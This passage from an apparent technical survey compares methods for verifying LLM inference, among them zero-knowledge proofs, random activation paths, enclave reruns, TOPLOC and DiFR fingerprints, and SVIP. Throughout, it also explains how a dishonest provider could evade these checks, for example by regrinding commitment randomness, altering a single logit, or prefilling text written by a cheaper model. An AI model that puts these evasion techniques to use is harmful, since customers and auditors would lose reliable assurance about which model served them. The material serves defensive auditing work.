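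A provider that can retry escapes detection every time, but it gets only one attempt when the challenge comes from outside. Lim and Yong fixed a set of GPT-2 commitments with two wrong chunks and tried 2,000 different challenges that each selected three chunks. The sample missed both wrong chunks in 75.5% of cases, close to the predicted 77%. Most attempts at cheating would still succeed, but the risk of being caught adds up over repeated audits.

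The service operator also has to prevent providers from retrying indirectly. Without the rule of one commitment record per request, a provider could register several and later present one that passes the challenge. If the challenge comes from a public randomness beacon, which publishes a new random number at fixed times, the provider could try to choose a favourable past round, so Lim and Yong require the round to be fixed in advance. Their software accepts an outside challenge, but the operator has to provide the registration service. They measured the proving times above without an outside challenge.

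### Packing several requests into one proof

Doubling TinyLlama's context from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because most of the work depends on the weights. Lim and Yong therefore pack several short requests into one trace. Each request has its own slot, and a mask prevents tokens in one slot from attending to tokens in another. In a test, they replaced the contents of every slot but one, and that slot's output didn't change.

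Proving twelve packed requests took 181.9 seconds, or 15.2 seconds each. Lim and Yong calculated from the time for one proof that twelve separate proofs would take 1,188 seconds, 6.5 times as long. They measured both versions for three requests, and the separate proofs took 2.5 times as long (295.6 seconds against 116.4).

The packed requests share one random sample. Suppose a provider steers all twelve answers by adding numbers at the same boundary, and the verifier draws two of the 45 interior chunks, as in this test. With twelve separate proofs, each with its own draw, the verifier would have a 42% chance of catching at least one altered request. The packed proof has one wrong chunk and one draw, so the chance of catching the provider is only 4.4%, the same as if it had steered a single answer.

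The auditor could use the time saved to check more chunks. Going from one request to twelve made the partial proof take 1.8 times as long. If a full proof grew by the same factor, it would take about 2,300 seconds for the whole pack, or 190 seconds per request. This rough estimate suggests that packing could provide full coverage in about twice the time per request of a separate partial proof that covers 4.4%.

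With packing, the verifier also needs the prompts and answers of all the requests in the pack, which raises the same privacy problem as shared Sable proofs. A request's place in the pack can affect its answer too, because the model numbers tokens by their position in the whole pack.

### Random paths through the activations

In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider commits to its activations in a Merkle tree, and the verifier recomputes a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. The method doesn't use cryptographic proofs of the computation.

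1. The verifier picks a random number in the output layer.
2. The provider opens that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier holds commitments to both the weights and the activations.
3. The verifier recomputes the number and compares it with the committed one.
4. It picks one of the numbers from the previous layer at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input.

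For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The path proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, because it consists mostly of raw numbers. It contains a row of 4,096 activations from each of 192 committed arrays (3.1 MB before compression) and a similar amount of weights, so it reveals part of the model.

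Anchuri and colleagues found that a substitute model's activations typically differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a substitute would often pass a random check of an isolated number in an early layer. Checking a path is more complicated than checking isolated numbers, but it includes a check in every layer.

The security argument depends on an assumption called trace separation, which is that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations also differ in enough places for a random path to reveal the difference. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5% on average. Across 25 texts, the average difference in activations rose from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last.

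These figures compare what the promised model computes from its own activations with what it computes from the substitute's. The verifier can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the promised model's activations for the request, so the figures don't directly show how well the protocol detects a swap. The verifier can only test whether each committed number follows from the ones before it. That test would probably detect a 5% difference in the weights, but it might be less reliable at detecting an 8-bit copy of the correct model, since the deviations could be close to rounding noise.

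A dishonest provider could also forge a trace to fit the output it wants. Anchuri and colleagues tried to do this by gradient descent. Over about 3.5 million paths, the forged activations never came closer than 0.373 to the true ones. In another attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to match. The smallest difference was 0.031.

A simpler attack would probably work better. The provider could keep the trace correct except for the score of the most likely token, which it lowers until the second most likely token is chosen. The path reveals this only if it starts at the altered score. Llama-2 has 32,000 possible tokens, so the chance of that is one in 32,000. Always checking the score of the chosen token wouldn't help, because that score is correct.

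Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if a layer has N numbers and the provider alters one of them, a single path finds it with a probability of at most 1/N. They leave security against arbitrary attacks on language models as an open question. Checking more paths raises the chance of detection, but in a layer with 4,096 numbers, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the altered one. The provider would then have to open about 95% of that layer's weights.

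### Choosing the most sensitive layers

An auditor can also favour the parts of a model where tampering is likely to do the most damage. *NanoZK* has a separate proof for each layer and ranks the layers by Fisher information per parameter, which estimates how strongly small changes to a layer's weights affect the output. In GPT-2, this ranking had a rank correlation of up to 0.92 with the effect of random noise. The table shows how much of the total sensitivity an auditor covers by checking half of the layers.

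| Model | Layers | Most sensitive half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 64.7% | 54.3% |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 62.4% | 50.6% |

These percentages are not detection rates, because an auditor that always checks the six most sensitive layers of GPT-2 never catches a provider that tampers only with the other six. Anyone can calculate the ranking for a published model, so the provider would know which layers it could safely alter. *NanoZK* presents the ranking as a way to save effort and assumes that the provider doesn't know which layers the auditor chose. If the auditor picks six layers uniformly at random, it catches tampering with any single layer half of the time.

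The system can also select layers at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Every layer then has some chance of being checked, but a provider can still tamper with the layer least likely to be selected. In addition, a layer that random noise barely affects may respond strongly to a carefully chosen change. Baser and colleagues rank layers by a different score, and the same objections apply if their ranking is predictable.

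*NanoZK* correctly requires the auditor to choose the layers after the provider has committed to all the boundaries. However, it suggests deriving the choice from a hash of those commitments, which would let the provider retry until the choice misses the layers it tampered with. Each commitment includes a random number that hides the activations, and the provider can change this number to get a new hash with little computation and without changing the activations. If the auditor checks half of the layers, a provider that has tampered with one would need two attempts on average.

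The published times for larger models are also uncertain. The widest complete layer that *NanoZK* proved had 128 activations per token, and the proof took 94.2 seconds on a CPU. The 68 seconds given for a GPT-2 layer, which has 768 activations per token, is a projection that assumes a GPU makes the main step 15 to 30 times faster. In the paper's test, a consumer GPU was at most eight times faster than a single CPU thread.

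### Rerunning blocks in an enclave

A provider that keeps its weights secret can have an enclave do the checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which does this for both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference. The provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of several layers and sends hashes of them to the client. The client later selects some blocks, and an enclave on the provider's side reruns them with the secret weights and reports whether the results match the record within a tolerance. Enclaves often have too little memory for a large model, but here the enclave only needs to hold one block at a time.

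In an example from Jin and colleagues, 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the client checks ten at random. The client has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of catching at least one wrong block. The chance is this high because the provider altered a tenth of the trace. If the provider had altered only one block, ten checks would catch it 1% of the time.

A trace with 1,000 blocks would normally come from fine-tuning, where the provider records many training steps. A single answer has far fewer blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers, or eight blocks of four layers each. Checking one block at random has a 12.5% chance of catching a change confined to a single block. If the provider used a different model throughout, every block would be wrong, so checking any one of them would reveal the change.

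If the client checks the same share of blocks, smaller blocks make widespread changes easier to catch. In one calculation, the provider changes 20% of the parameters during fine-tuning and the client checks 30% of the blocks. The probability of detection is 51.4% with blocks of four layers and rises to 76.3% with blocks of two, because the same change then affects twice as many blocks. Smaller blocks don't help against a change at a single point, which still affects only one block.

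Recording slowed the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B by 18 to 36% across the three block sizes that Jin and colleagues tried, and the smallest blocks caused the largest slowdown. Checking one block in the enclave took 21 to 76 seconds.

The provider can see when the enclave is active, which may reveal which blocks the client tends to check. If the client often checks the first block and rarely the last, the provider can move its alterations to the end. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until all the commitments are in before checking. That is possible for a fine-tuning run, but an inference service keeps taking new requests while the client audits earlier ones. If the client instead chooses blocks uniformly at random, the provider has no pattern to exploit.

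The tolerance is also a weakness at 16-bit precision. With BF16, rounding differences between the GPU and the enclave were often about as large as the smallest alterations that changed the model's output. Jin and colleagues argue that a provider would rarely have time to find such an alteration while the customer waits, but they don't treat this as a guarantee. They recommend at least FP32 for inference, where the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. As with TAO, switching from BF16 to FP32 would slow the service.

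## Locality-sensitive hashing of activations

A verifier that holds the published weights can rerun the whole model on the finished answer and compare a fingerprint of the activations with the one the provider sent. It doesn't have to choose which part of the run to check, because an error in any layer can show up in the comparison. However, the comparison has to tolerate rounding differences.

### Hashes that keep similar inputs together

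*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GPUs contributed by outsiders. Each contributor downloads the current weights, computes an ordinary hash (SHA-256) of the file and discards the file if the hash differs from the official one. This works for files because every copy must be identical. The same check on activations would reject most honest runs on different GPUs.

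Locality-sensitive hashing is likely to give similar inputs the same hash. *TENNOR* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which two inputs within a distance r get the same hash with probability at least p₁, and two inputs more than c × r apart do so with probability at most p₂, where p₂ is less than p₁. A simple version uses the position of the largest number in a list as the hash. The lists (3.1, 9.4, 2.2) and (3.2, 9.3, 2.2) both give "second", while (8.0, 1.1, 2.5) gives "first".

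TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed at Prime Intellect, uses locality-sensitive hashing more loosely. Two honest runs can produce quite different byte strings, but the verifier can recover numbers from the provider's string and check that they are close to its own.

### How TOPLOC works

The provider makes one fingerprint for every 32 tokens it generates.

1. It collects the last layer's activations for the 32 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
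2. It keeps the 128 largest and their positions.
3. It divides each position by a modulus and keeps the remainder, having chosen the modulus so that all 128 remainders differ. This is necessary because two bytes can represent only 65,536 different positions.
4. It computes the polynomial that passes through the 128 pairs of remainder and activation, and sends the polynomial's coefficients and the modulus.

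Suppose it kept only three activations, at positions 5, 12 and 30, with the values 9, 6 and 16. A modulus of 3 doesn't work, because 12 and 30 both leave a remainder of 0. A modulus of 4 gives the remainders 1, 0 and 2. The polynomial through the points (1, 9), (0, 6) and (2, 16) is

P(x) = 6 + x + 2x²,

so the fingerprint consists of the modulus 4 and the coefficients 6, 1 and 2.

The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill. If its three largest activations are also at positions 5, 12 and 30, it evaluates P at 1, 0 and 2, recovers 9, 6 and 16, and compares them with its own values. If it finds a large activation at position 7 instead of 30, it evaluates P(3) and gets 27, which is unrelated to the activation there. The verifier can thus check the positions without being given a list of them. With such a small modulus, some wrong positions would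 go unnoticed, since position 9 leaves the same remainder as position 5, but this is rare with a modulus in the tens of thousands.

The real system does this arithmetic in a finite field whose prime fits into 16 bits, so each coefficient takes two bytes. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients, which take 256 bytes, and the modulus takes two more. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262,144 bytes for all the activations. Most of this thousandfold saving comes from keeping only 128 activations. Storing their positions and values directly would take 528 bytes, so the polynomial roughly halves the size.

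The fingerprints for a 500-token answer take up about 4 KB. Those for the 100,000 long queries to Llama-3.1-70B mentioned earlier would take up 3.3 GB instead of 6.7 TB.

### Comparing exponents and mantissas

A BF16 number has a sign, an exponent and a 7-bit mantissa. The exponent gives the nearest power of two below the number, and the mantissa gives the number's place between that power and the next. The number 6.5 is 4 × 1.625, so it has an exponent of 2 and a mantissa of 80 out of 128. The number 6.75 has the same exponent and a mantissa of 88.

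TOPLOC compares the two parts separately. With the limits that Ong and colleagues set for 16-bit runs, the verifier rejects a window of 32 tokens in any of three cases:

- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Among the numbers whose exponents agree, the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average.
- The median mantissa difference is more than 8.

The first limit has to be generous because tiny rounding differences can change an exponent. For example, 2 and the BF16 number just below it have different exponents. Rounding can also change which activations are the 128 largest. An activation barely among them on one GPU may fall just outside them on another, and the verifier then evaluates the polynomial at a position the provider never recorded. The result is close to a random 16-bit number, so its exponent has only about a 1 in 256 chance of matching. An unrelated run would therefore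 have mismatches in nearly all 128 places.

### Results of the 2025 tests

Ong and colleagues compared honest runs that differed in GPU type, in how the model was split across GPUs and in the order of operations. They found at most 28 exponent mismatches. When the provider added hidden instructions to the prompt, they found at least 67. Any limit from 28 to 66 would have accepted every honest run and rejected every run with an altered prompt.

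The method also caught every substitution of another model and distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit runs. The tests produced no false alarms and no misses, but they covered a limited set of models and machines. The limit of 38 mismatches is only ten above the worst honest run, so an honest run of a model with larger rounding differences could exceed it. Later tests by another group found much larger differences in some models.

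### What the verifier needs

To check a fingerprint, the verifier needs the weights, the exact prompt and a GPU large enough to run the model. Most customers can't do this themselves, so Ong and colleagues expect other providers to do it for them. If the weights are secret, only the model's owner can run the check, although the owner could still use it to find faults in its own service.

Estimates of how much computation a check takes vary. Jaghouar and colleagues say a check is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. In a later production run, Prime Intellect measured a typical speedup of 25 times. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a prefill throughput only 3 to 5 times that of decoding. Much of the variation probably comes from batching, because a provider that handles many requests together spends less time per request fetching weights, which leaves less for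 the verifier to save. At a speedup of 25 times, one GPU can check all the output of 25 serving GPUs. At 3 to 5 times, checking every request would add 20 to 33% to the computation, and random audits would make more sense.

Making the fingerprints adds little overhead for the provider. In the INTELLECT-2 run, it reduced throughput by only about 1%, because a CPU computed the fingerprints while the GPU continued with the next tokens. The provider can send the answer immediately, without waiting for the verdict.

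### Deviations that can escape

**8-bit arithmetic.** A limit of 10 on the mean mantissa difference allows the largest activations to be off by roughly 4 to 8% on average. Rounding to 8 bits can change individual weights by several per cent, but these errors partly cancel when the model adds thousands of products, so the remaining error may be within the limit. 16-bit arithmetic is easier to distinguish from 32-bit because honest 32-bit runs differ little from each other.

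Published accounts disagree about how well TOPLOC detects quantization, the storage of weights at lower precision. Jaghouar and colleagues report that it does so reliably, while Karvonen and colleagues say its single set of limits for all models misses small deviations of this kind. When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated the limits for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens and also detected 8-bit caches. This suggests that the fingerprints contain enough information to detect quantization, but that limits loose enough for every model don't make full use of it.

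The gap matters because 8-bit services can give worse answers. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark, compared 19 commercial services that offered the model gpt-oss-120B. The six labelled as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored lower than the 16-bit services, by 5.5 percentage points on one mathematics test and 9 points on another. The services may also have differed in other ways, so 8-bit arithmetic may not account for the whole loss.

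Ong and colleagues didn't test whether TOPLOC detects a provider that compresses its KV cache. Compression can affect the last layer about as much as 8-bit weights do.

A light fine-tune or a minor edit to the prompt may change the activations too little to exceed the limits. In the test with hidden instructions, up to 61 of the 128 exponents still matched, even though the instructions were meant to change the answer. Altering a few words in a long prompt could affect the activations much less.

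The fingerprint shows that certain activations belong to a certain text, but not that the model generated the text. If a small model generates the answer and the large model then processes it in one prefill, the activations are genuine and the check passes. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider would gain nothing this way, because it still has to run the correct model at the same cost. But they also cite a figure that puts prefill at 3 to 5 times the throughput of decoding, so the provider could still save money if the small model is cheap enough.

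Speculative decoding is a legitimate technique in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves the large model's probabilities. TOPLOC can't detect whether the provider applied that rule.

A provider could alter earlier layers in ways that barely change the last-layer values TOPLOC records. Baser and colleagues lowered TOPLOC's detection rate with attacks of this kind.

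### Does a matching last layer mean comparable quality?

Ong and colleagues reply that a cheaper model that could imitate the expensive model's last-layer activations would have to be about as good. This is correct if the imitation is complete, because the model computes its token scores directly from those activations. Two runs with identical last-layer activations therefore give every token the same probability.

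TOPLOC records only the 128 largest of 131,072 activation values, an average of four per token, and accepts errors in those. Choosing the largest is sensible because Lim and Yong's canonical model stopped working without its most extreme values, but a model with the right large activations isn't necessarily a good one. Nobody has shown that when the recorded values match, the other 99.9% must also be nearly right.

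The reply also concerns only average quality, which does little to reassure a customer who depends on one particular answer. A provider that altered only the choice between almost equally likely tokens could match the original model on every benchmark and still change the meaning of a sentence. The BF16 tests by Jin and colleagues suggest that no choice of limits would reliably catch changes this small.

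The reply doesn't apply to text written by a cheaper model. The provider runs the real model on the finished text, so it doesn't need to imitate that model's activations, and the answer is only as good as the cheaper model's.

### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. It relies on a common sampling method that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and verifier start from the same seed, they add the same random numbers, and only rounding differences can cause them to pick different tokens.

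Suppose the verifier computes a score of 5.0 for "know" and 4.9 for "have", and the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 and 0.5. Adding these to the scores gives totals of 5.3 and 5.4, so the model should choose "have". If the provider returned "know", the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned a word with a total of 2.1, the gap is 3.3. The verifier caps very large gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens.

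In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The provider needs to send only the text, but it must use the agreed seed and a known sampling procedure. As with Sable, a seed chosen by the customer also stops the provider from picking among several answers.

The second method, Activation-DiFR, is an alternative to TOPLOC's fingerprint. Both sides multiply the whole list of activations by the same random matrix, which compresses 4,096 numbers to as few as two or eight. Such projections approximately preserve distances, so the verifier measures the distance between the two short lists instead of the full ones. Every activation contributes to the result, whereas TOPLOC keeps only the largest ones.

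The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. A value of 1 means the check separated honest from altered batches perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Deviation | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
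|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

Checking activations detects a compressed cache within 16 tokens, so this method can verify a single short answer. Token-DiFR needs several thousand tokens to detect the same fault, because more than 95% of the time the model still picks the token it would have picked without compression. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to auditing a service than to checking individual answers.

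Activation-DiFR can't detect the two sampling faults, however many tokens it checks. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such fault in practice, a bug at the AI company Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens. A check of the activations would have missed it because the fault came after the last layer.

Token-DiFR also failed to detect the change in temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. In this test, the honest runs came from several GPU set-ups, and the differences between them masked the change. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

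### How different GPUs affect the fingerprints

Karvonen and colleagues also measured how much data each kind of fingerprint needs to detect an 8-bit cache within 32 tokens. They counted one byte for each number in a fingerprint and used the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

| Model and GPUs | Target | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same GPU type | 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
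| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 checked on H200 | 0.95 | 1.44 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 checked on H200 | 0.999 | 7.25 | 32 |

Using a different type of GPU increased the data needed for the 0.999 target by a factor of 26 for Activation-DiFR and 57 for TOPLOC. Counted the same way, TOPLOC's usual 128 numbers per 32 tokens take up 4 bytes per token, which is ample when the GPUs match but probably too little for even the lower target when they don't. This model's honest runs may vary so much because it is a mixture of experts, in which a small rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

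Changing the software can have a similar effect. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM, its token choices deviated from the reference about as much as with an 8-bit cache. They left those runs out of their main honest group. Anyone who uses the method has to decide whether to count such runs as honest, because a check strict enough to catch the 8-bit cache would also reject providers that use that library.

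### An audit of five commercial services

When a model always picks the highest-scoring token, the customer and provider don't need to agree on a random seed, so the customer can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services that offered Llama-3.1-8B. They collected about 500,000 tokens from each service and compared them with the output of their own 16-bit copy of the model.

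Groq's result was between those of the 16-bit copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit copy, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra had an innocent reason, since both used an older template for formatting conversations, which changes the prompt the model receives. A large deviation therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but finding the cause requires further investigation.

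A dishonest provider could also use the correct model only for requests that turn off random sampling. The customer needs to control the seed to check ordinary requests. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers agree on one sampling procedure. They haven't tested their method with speculative decoding.

### Use in training and inference networks

In INTELLECT-2, outside contributors generated answers for training the model. Each answer came with TOPLOC fingerprints, and trusted validators checked randomly chosen batches. Contributors lost rewards if a batch failed the check.

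Jaghouar and colleagues added two tests for faults that TOPLOC can't detect. The first checks the probability that the large model assigned to each token. If a smaller model wrote the text, many of these probabilities are near zero. The second test prevents contributors from ending answers early to save work. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end where the model assigned a probability above 10% to stopping.

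The second test can reject honest runs and accept dishonest ones. If the probability of stopping at some point is 5%, an honest run that reaches it stops there one time in 20 and fails the test. A dishonest contributor can stop at the first point where the probability exceeds 10% and pass, although an honest run would usually continue. A fixed seed removes both problems because it determines whether the model should stop at each point.

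In its next project, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), Prime Intellect announced a second version of TOPLOC that uses reproducible random numbers for sampling, much like Token-DiFR. The new version also covers models split across several contributors' machines. Validators check the final result first and accept the whole group's work if it passes. Otherwise, they check one stage at a time until they find the first faulty machine.

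According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs took part and produced four million samples. The company penalised contributors 37 times and gives a false alarm rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 divided by four million. It doesn't explain how it knew that all 37 penalties were false alarms. If they were, TOPLOC caught no cheating during the run, so the results don't measure its detection rate. They do suggest that TOPLOC can run on a wide mix of consumer and data-centre GPUs with very few false alarms.

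Other networks use similar fingerprints. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes Grail Proof, which summarises the 32 largest activations of each token in four bytes, half what TOPLOC uses. Its tolerances adapt to differences between types of hardware. The paper claims about 148 bits of security, but a figure like that normally measures how hard it is to forge a fingerprint by guessing, not how often an 8-bit copy of the right model would pass.

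### SVIP: a check without the model

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a fingerprint that a customer can check without running the large model. A platform, such as a marketplace for computing power, must train several small neural networks for each model on offer.

1. The platform gives the customer a secret of 48 bits and gives the provider an encoded version of it.
2. The provider runs the requested model on the prompt. It feeds the last layer's activations and the encoded secret into one of the small networks, and returns the resulting 1,024 numbers (about 4 KB).
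3. The customer uses a second network to turn these into a list of 128 numbers.
4. A third network computes another list of 128 numbers from the prompt and the secret. The customer accepts if the two lists are close.

The platform trains the networks so that the lists match when the activations come from the requested model. For Llama-2-13B, the check takes the customer 5.6 milliseconds. The customer's networks need 1.4 GB of memory, which an ordinary computer has.

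Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It rejected 3.0 to 4.4% of honest requests and accepted at most 2.4% of requests that the provider had run on a smaller model. For Llama-2-13B and its substitutes, a classifier given only the answers rejected 36% of honest answers and accepted 59% of substituted ones. The substitutes in SVIP's main test had at most 7 billion parameters and came from separately trained models, so the results don't show whether SVIP would detect an 8-bit copy of the requested model.

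The false alarm rate is high because Sun and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 5% of honest requests. They propose judging a provider on many requests instead of one. They calculate that 30 are enough to make errors very rare, but this assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on every request. If it swaps Llama-3.1-70B for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 10% of requests, its failure rate rises from 3.1% to 12.7%. It would take about 150 requests to distinguish the two rates with a 1% chance of error in each direction.

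SVIP's fingerprint also covers less of the run than TOPLOC's. It comes from the activations for the prompt, so it doesn't show which model generated the answer.

Its security depends on the secret. Without one, a provider could produce an acceptable fingerprint without running any language model. In a test, this worked 99.9% of the time. Even with a secret, a provider can learn to imitate the fingerprints from enough examples, so the platform must replace each secret after 400 to 600 requests. A provider that poses as a customer can also collect secrets and learn to decode new ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the system can handle 80 to 120 million requests before the platform must retrain the networks. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

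That estimate treats the system as secure as long as an attacker recovers fewer than half of new secrets. It is based on an attacker who had collected 200,000 secrets and could already recover 12 to 40% of new ones. An attacker with 10,000 collected secrets recovered none, so a cautious platform would retrain after 4 to 6 million requests.

### How many false alarms a network can afford

In some proposed networks, one failed check can cost a provider all the earnings it hasn't yet received. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, suggest activation fingerprints as one possible check for such a network and calculate how accurate the check must be. Let f be the false alarm rate, d the detection rate, ε the share of income that honest providers are willing to lose to false alarms, and γ the gain from cheating as a share of the payment. Audits can deter cheating without driving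 honest providers away only if

f / d ≤ ε / γ.

More frequent audits don't help a check that fails this condition, because they raise honest providers' losses and dishonest providers' penalties in the same proportion. If honest providers accept losing 1% of their payment and cheaters can gain as much as the full payment, the false alarm rate can be at most one hundredth of the detection rate.

SVIP's false alarm rate of 3 to 4.4% is too high to meet this condition on single requests. VeriLLM's 1.9% is also too high. A DiFR check that flags 1% of honest batches would meet the condition only if it caught all cheating. At the false alarm rate Prime Intellect reports, TOPLOC would need to detect only about 0.1% of cheating. If its false alarm rate stays as low on new models and GPUs, it could deter a provider from saving money with a cheaper model, even if TOPLOC's limits let most 8-bit runs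 pass.

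## The approaches compared on one workload

Ong et al. and Baser et al. each published a table comparing several verification methods on Llama-2-13B. Their figures for zkLLM's overhead differ enough to change any estimate for a real service.

### What the published figures measure

The last column gives the quantity that each zkLLM figure originally described.

| Figure | Ong and colleagues | Baser and colleagues | What it measures |
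|---|---|---|---|
| 986 s | Committing overhead per token | Not listed | Committing to the weights, once per model |
| 803 s | Validation time | Prover time | Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| 3.95 s | Not listed | Verification time | Verifying that proof |
| 11 MB | Commitment size per token | Listed as 5.5 KB per token | Commitment to the weights, once per model |
| 188 kB | Not listed | Not listed | The proof of one pass |

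Baser and colleagues have the times right. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), which describes a system built on zkLLM, gives roughly 15 minutes for proving one run with an input of 2,048 tokens.

A provider publishes the 11 MB commitment once, however many tokens it later generates, and sends a 188 kB proof for each pass. Over 2,048 tokens, the proof comes to about 92 bytes per token. Neither table gives this figure correctly. Dividing the commitment by 2,048 gives 5.5 KB, but no provider sends that amount for each token.

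Ong and colleagues estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate, assuming that each token needs its own proving and validation time. But if the prompt is short, a finished answer of that length fits into a single 2,048-token pass, which would take about 13 minutes to prove and four seconds to verify. If every token needs its own full-length proof, the proving estimate is closer to the truth, because 2,000 such proofs would take 18.6 days, but verifying them would still take only 2.2 hours. zkLLM's timings come from passes over existing text, so they don't include a check of how the model chose each token. However, one pass computes the scores at every position, so adding that check should take much less work than a new proof per token.

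The tables also conflict on the simplest check, in which the provider sends all its last-layer activations and the verifier compares them with its own. Ong and colleagues list no errors for this check. Baser and colleagues list a detection rate of 0%, although their text describes the check as a high-accuracy upper bound. The 0% is implausible because they list 82.59% for TOPLOC, and a verifier that has all the activations can compute TOPLOC's fingerprint from them, so it should do at least as well.

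Baser and colleagues' memory figures for the verifier are also hard to reconcile. They list 71 GB for TOPLOC and 25 GB for the full activations, but both checks run the same model over the same text. The weights take up 26 GB, so the 71 GB may include memory that the serving software reserves in advance. If so, a verifier could need much less.

### A doubt about the speed of tensor commitments

With tensor commitments, Baser and colleagues' own method, the provider fits polynomials through every layer's activations and commits to them. The verifier, which needs no GPU, then selects some layers, samples numbers from them, and recomputes each number from its committed inputs and the published weights.

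Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, each of which outputs 5,120 activations per token, or about 105 million numbers in total for the 512 tokens in Baser and colleagues' test. They report that the commitment step took 3.5 milliseconds. Committing to all the activations in that time would mean processing 30 billion numbers per second. zkLLM committed to 13 billion weights in 986 seconds, or 13 million per second, on the same type of GPU and with the same elliptic curve (the mathematical structure behind both commitments).

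Better code and a different scheme could explain part of this 2,300-fold difference, but probably not all of it. The published run may have committed to only some of the activations, in which case the verifier couldn't audit the others. At zkLLM's speed, committing to all of them would take eight seconds, nearly as long as the inference. The published overhead of 1% therefore needs independent confirmation.

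### Who made the comparisons

Most of TOPLOC's developers work at Prime Intellect, which uses the method in its own projects. Theseus AI Labs paid for part of the work on tensor commitments and employs three of the eight authors. Each team measured its own method. Several figures for the other methods, such as 1.7 and 5.6 milliseconds for SVIP, are identical in both tables, so Baser and colleagues probably didn't measure them again.

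The other comparisons discussed so far have a similar weakness, because the researchers who made them had proposed methods of their own. Karvonen and colleagues tested TOPLOC against their own fingerprint, and Solberg compared zkLLM and FlashProve with Sable. Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds for zkLLM's prover on Llama-2-7B, compared with 620 seconds in the original tests, but they were also proposing an alternative. For a fairer comparison, a group with no method to promote would need to run all the systems on the same model and hardware, against the same attacks.

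### A million answers a day

Suppose a service runs a 13-billion-parameter model and returns a million 1,000-token answers a day, with prompts short enough to ignore. At the speed Baser and colleagues measured for ordinary inference, one answer takes about 20 seconds, so the service would need 230 A100s if each handled one request at a time, or 23 if batching raised throughput tenfold.

Proving every answer with zkLLM would take half a million proofs a day if two answers shared each 2,048-token pass. At 803 seconds per proof, that would occupy about 4,600 A100s around the clock. If every answer needed its own full-length pass, the service would need about 9,300 A100s.

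**Proving everything with Sable.** Solberg measured 92.5 seconds to prove one sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, and 253 seconds to prove four. These timings fit a fixed 39 seconds per proof plus 13 milliseconds per token. If both parts shrink in proportion to the number of parameters, a 1,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter model would take 21 seconds to prove alone, nine seconds in a batch of four, or six seconds in a batch of sixteen. Proving every answer would then take 240 GPUs with one answer per proof, 105 with four, or 72 with sixteen.

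Sable's proofs are much larger than zkLLM's, at up to 141 MB for every four answers. The service would send up to 35 TB of proofs a day, or a steady 3.3 gigabits per second, compared with about 4 GB a day for the text of the answers.

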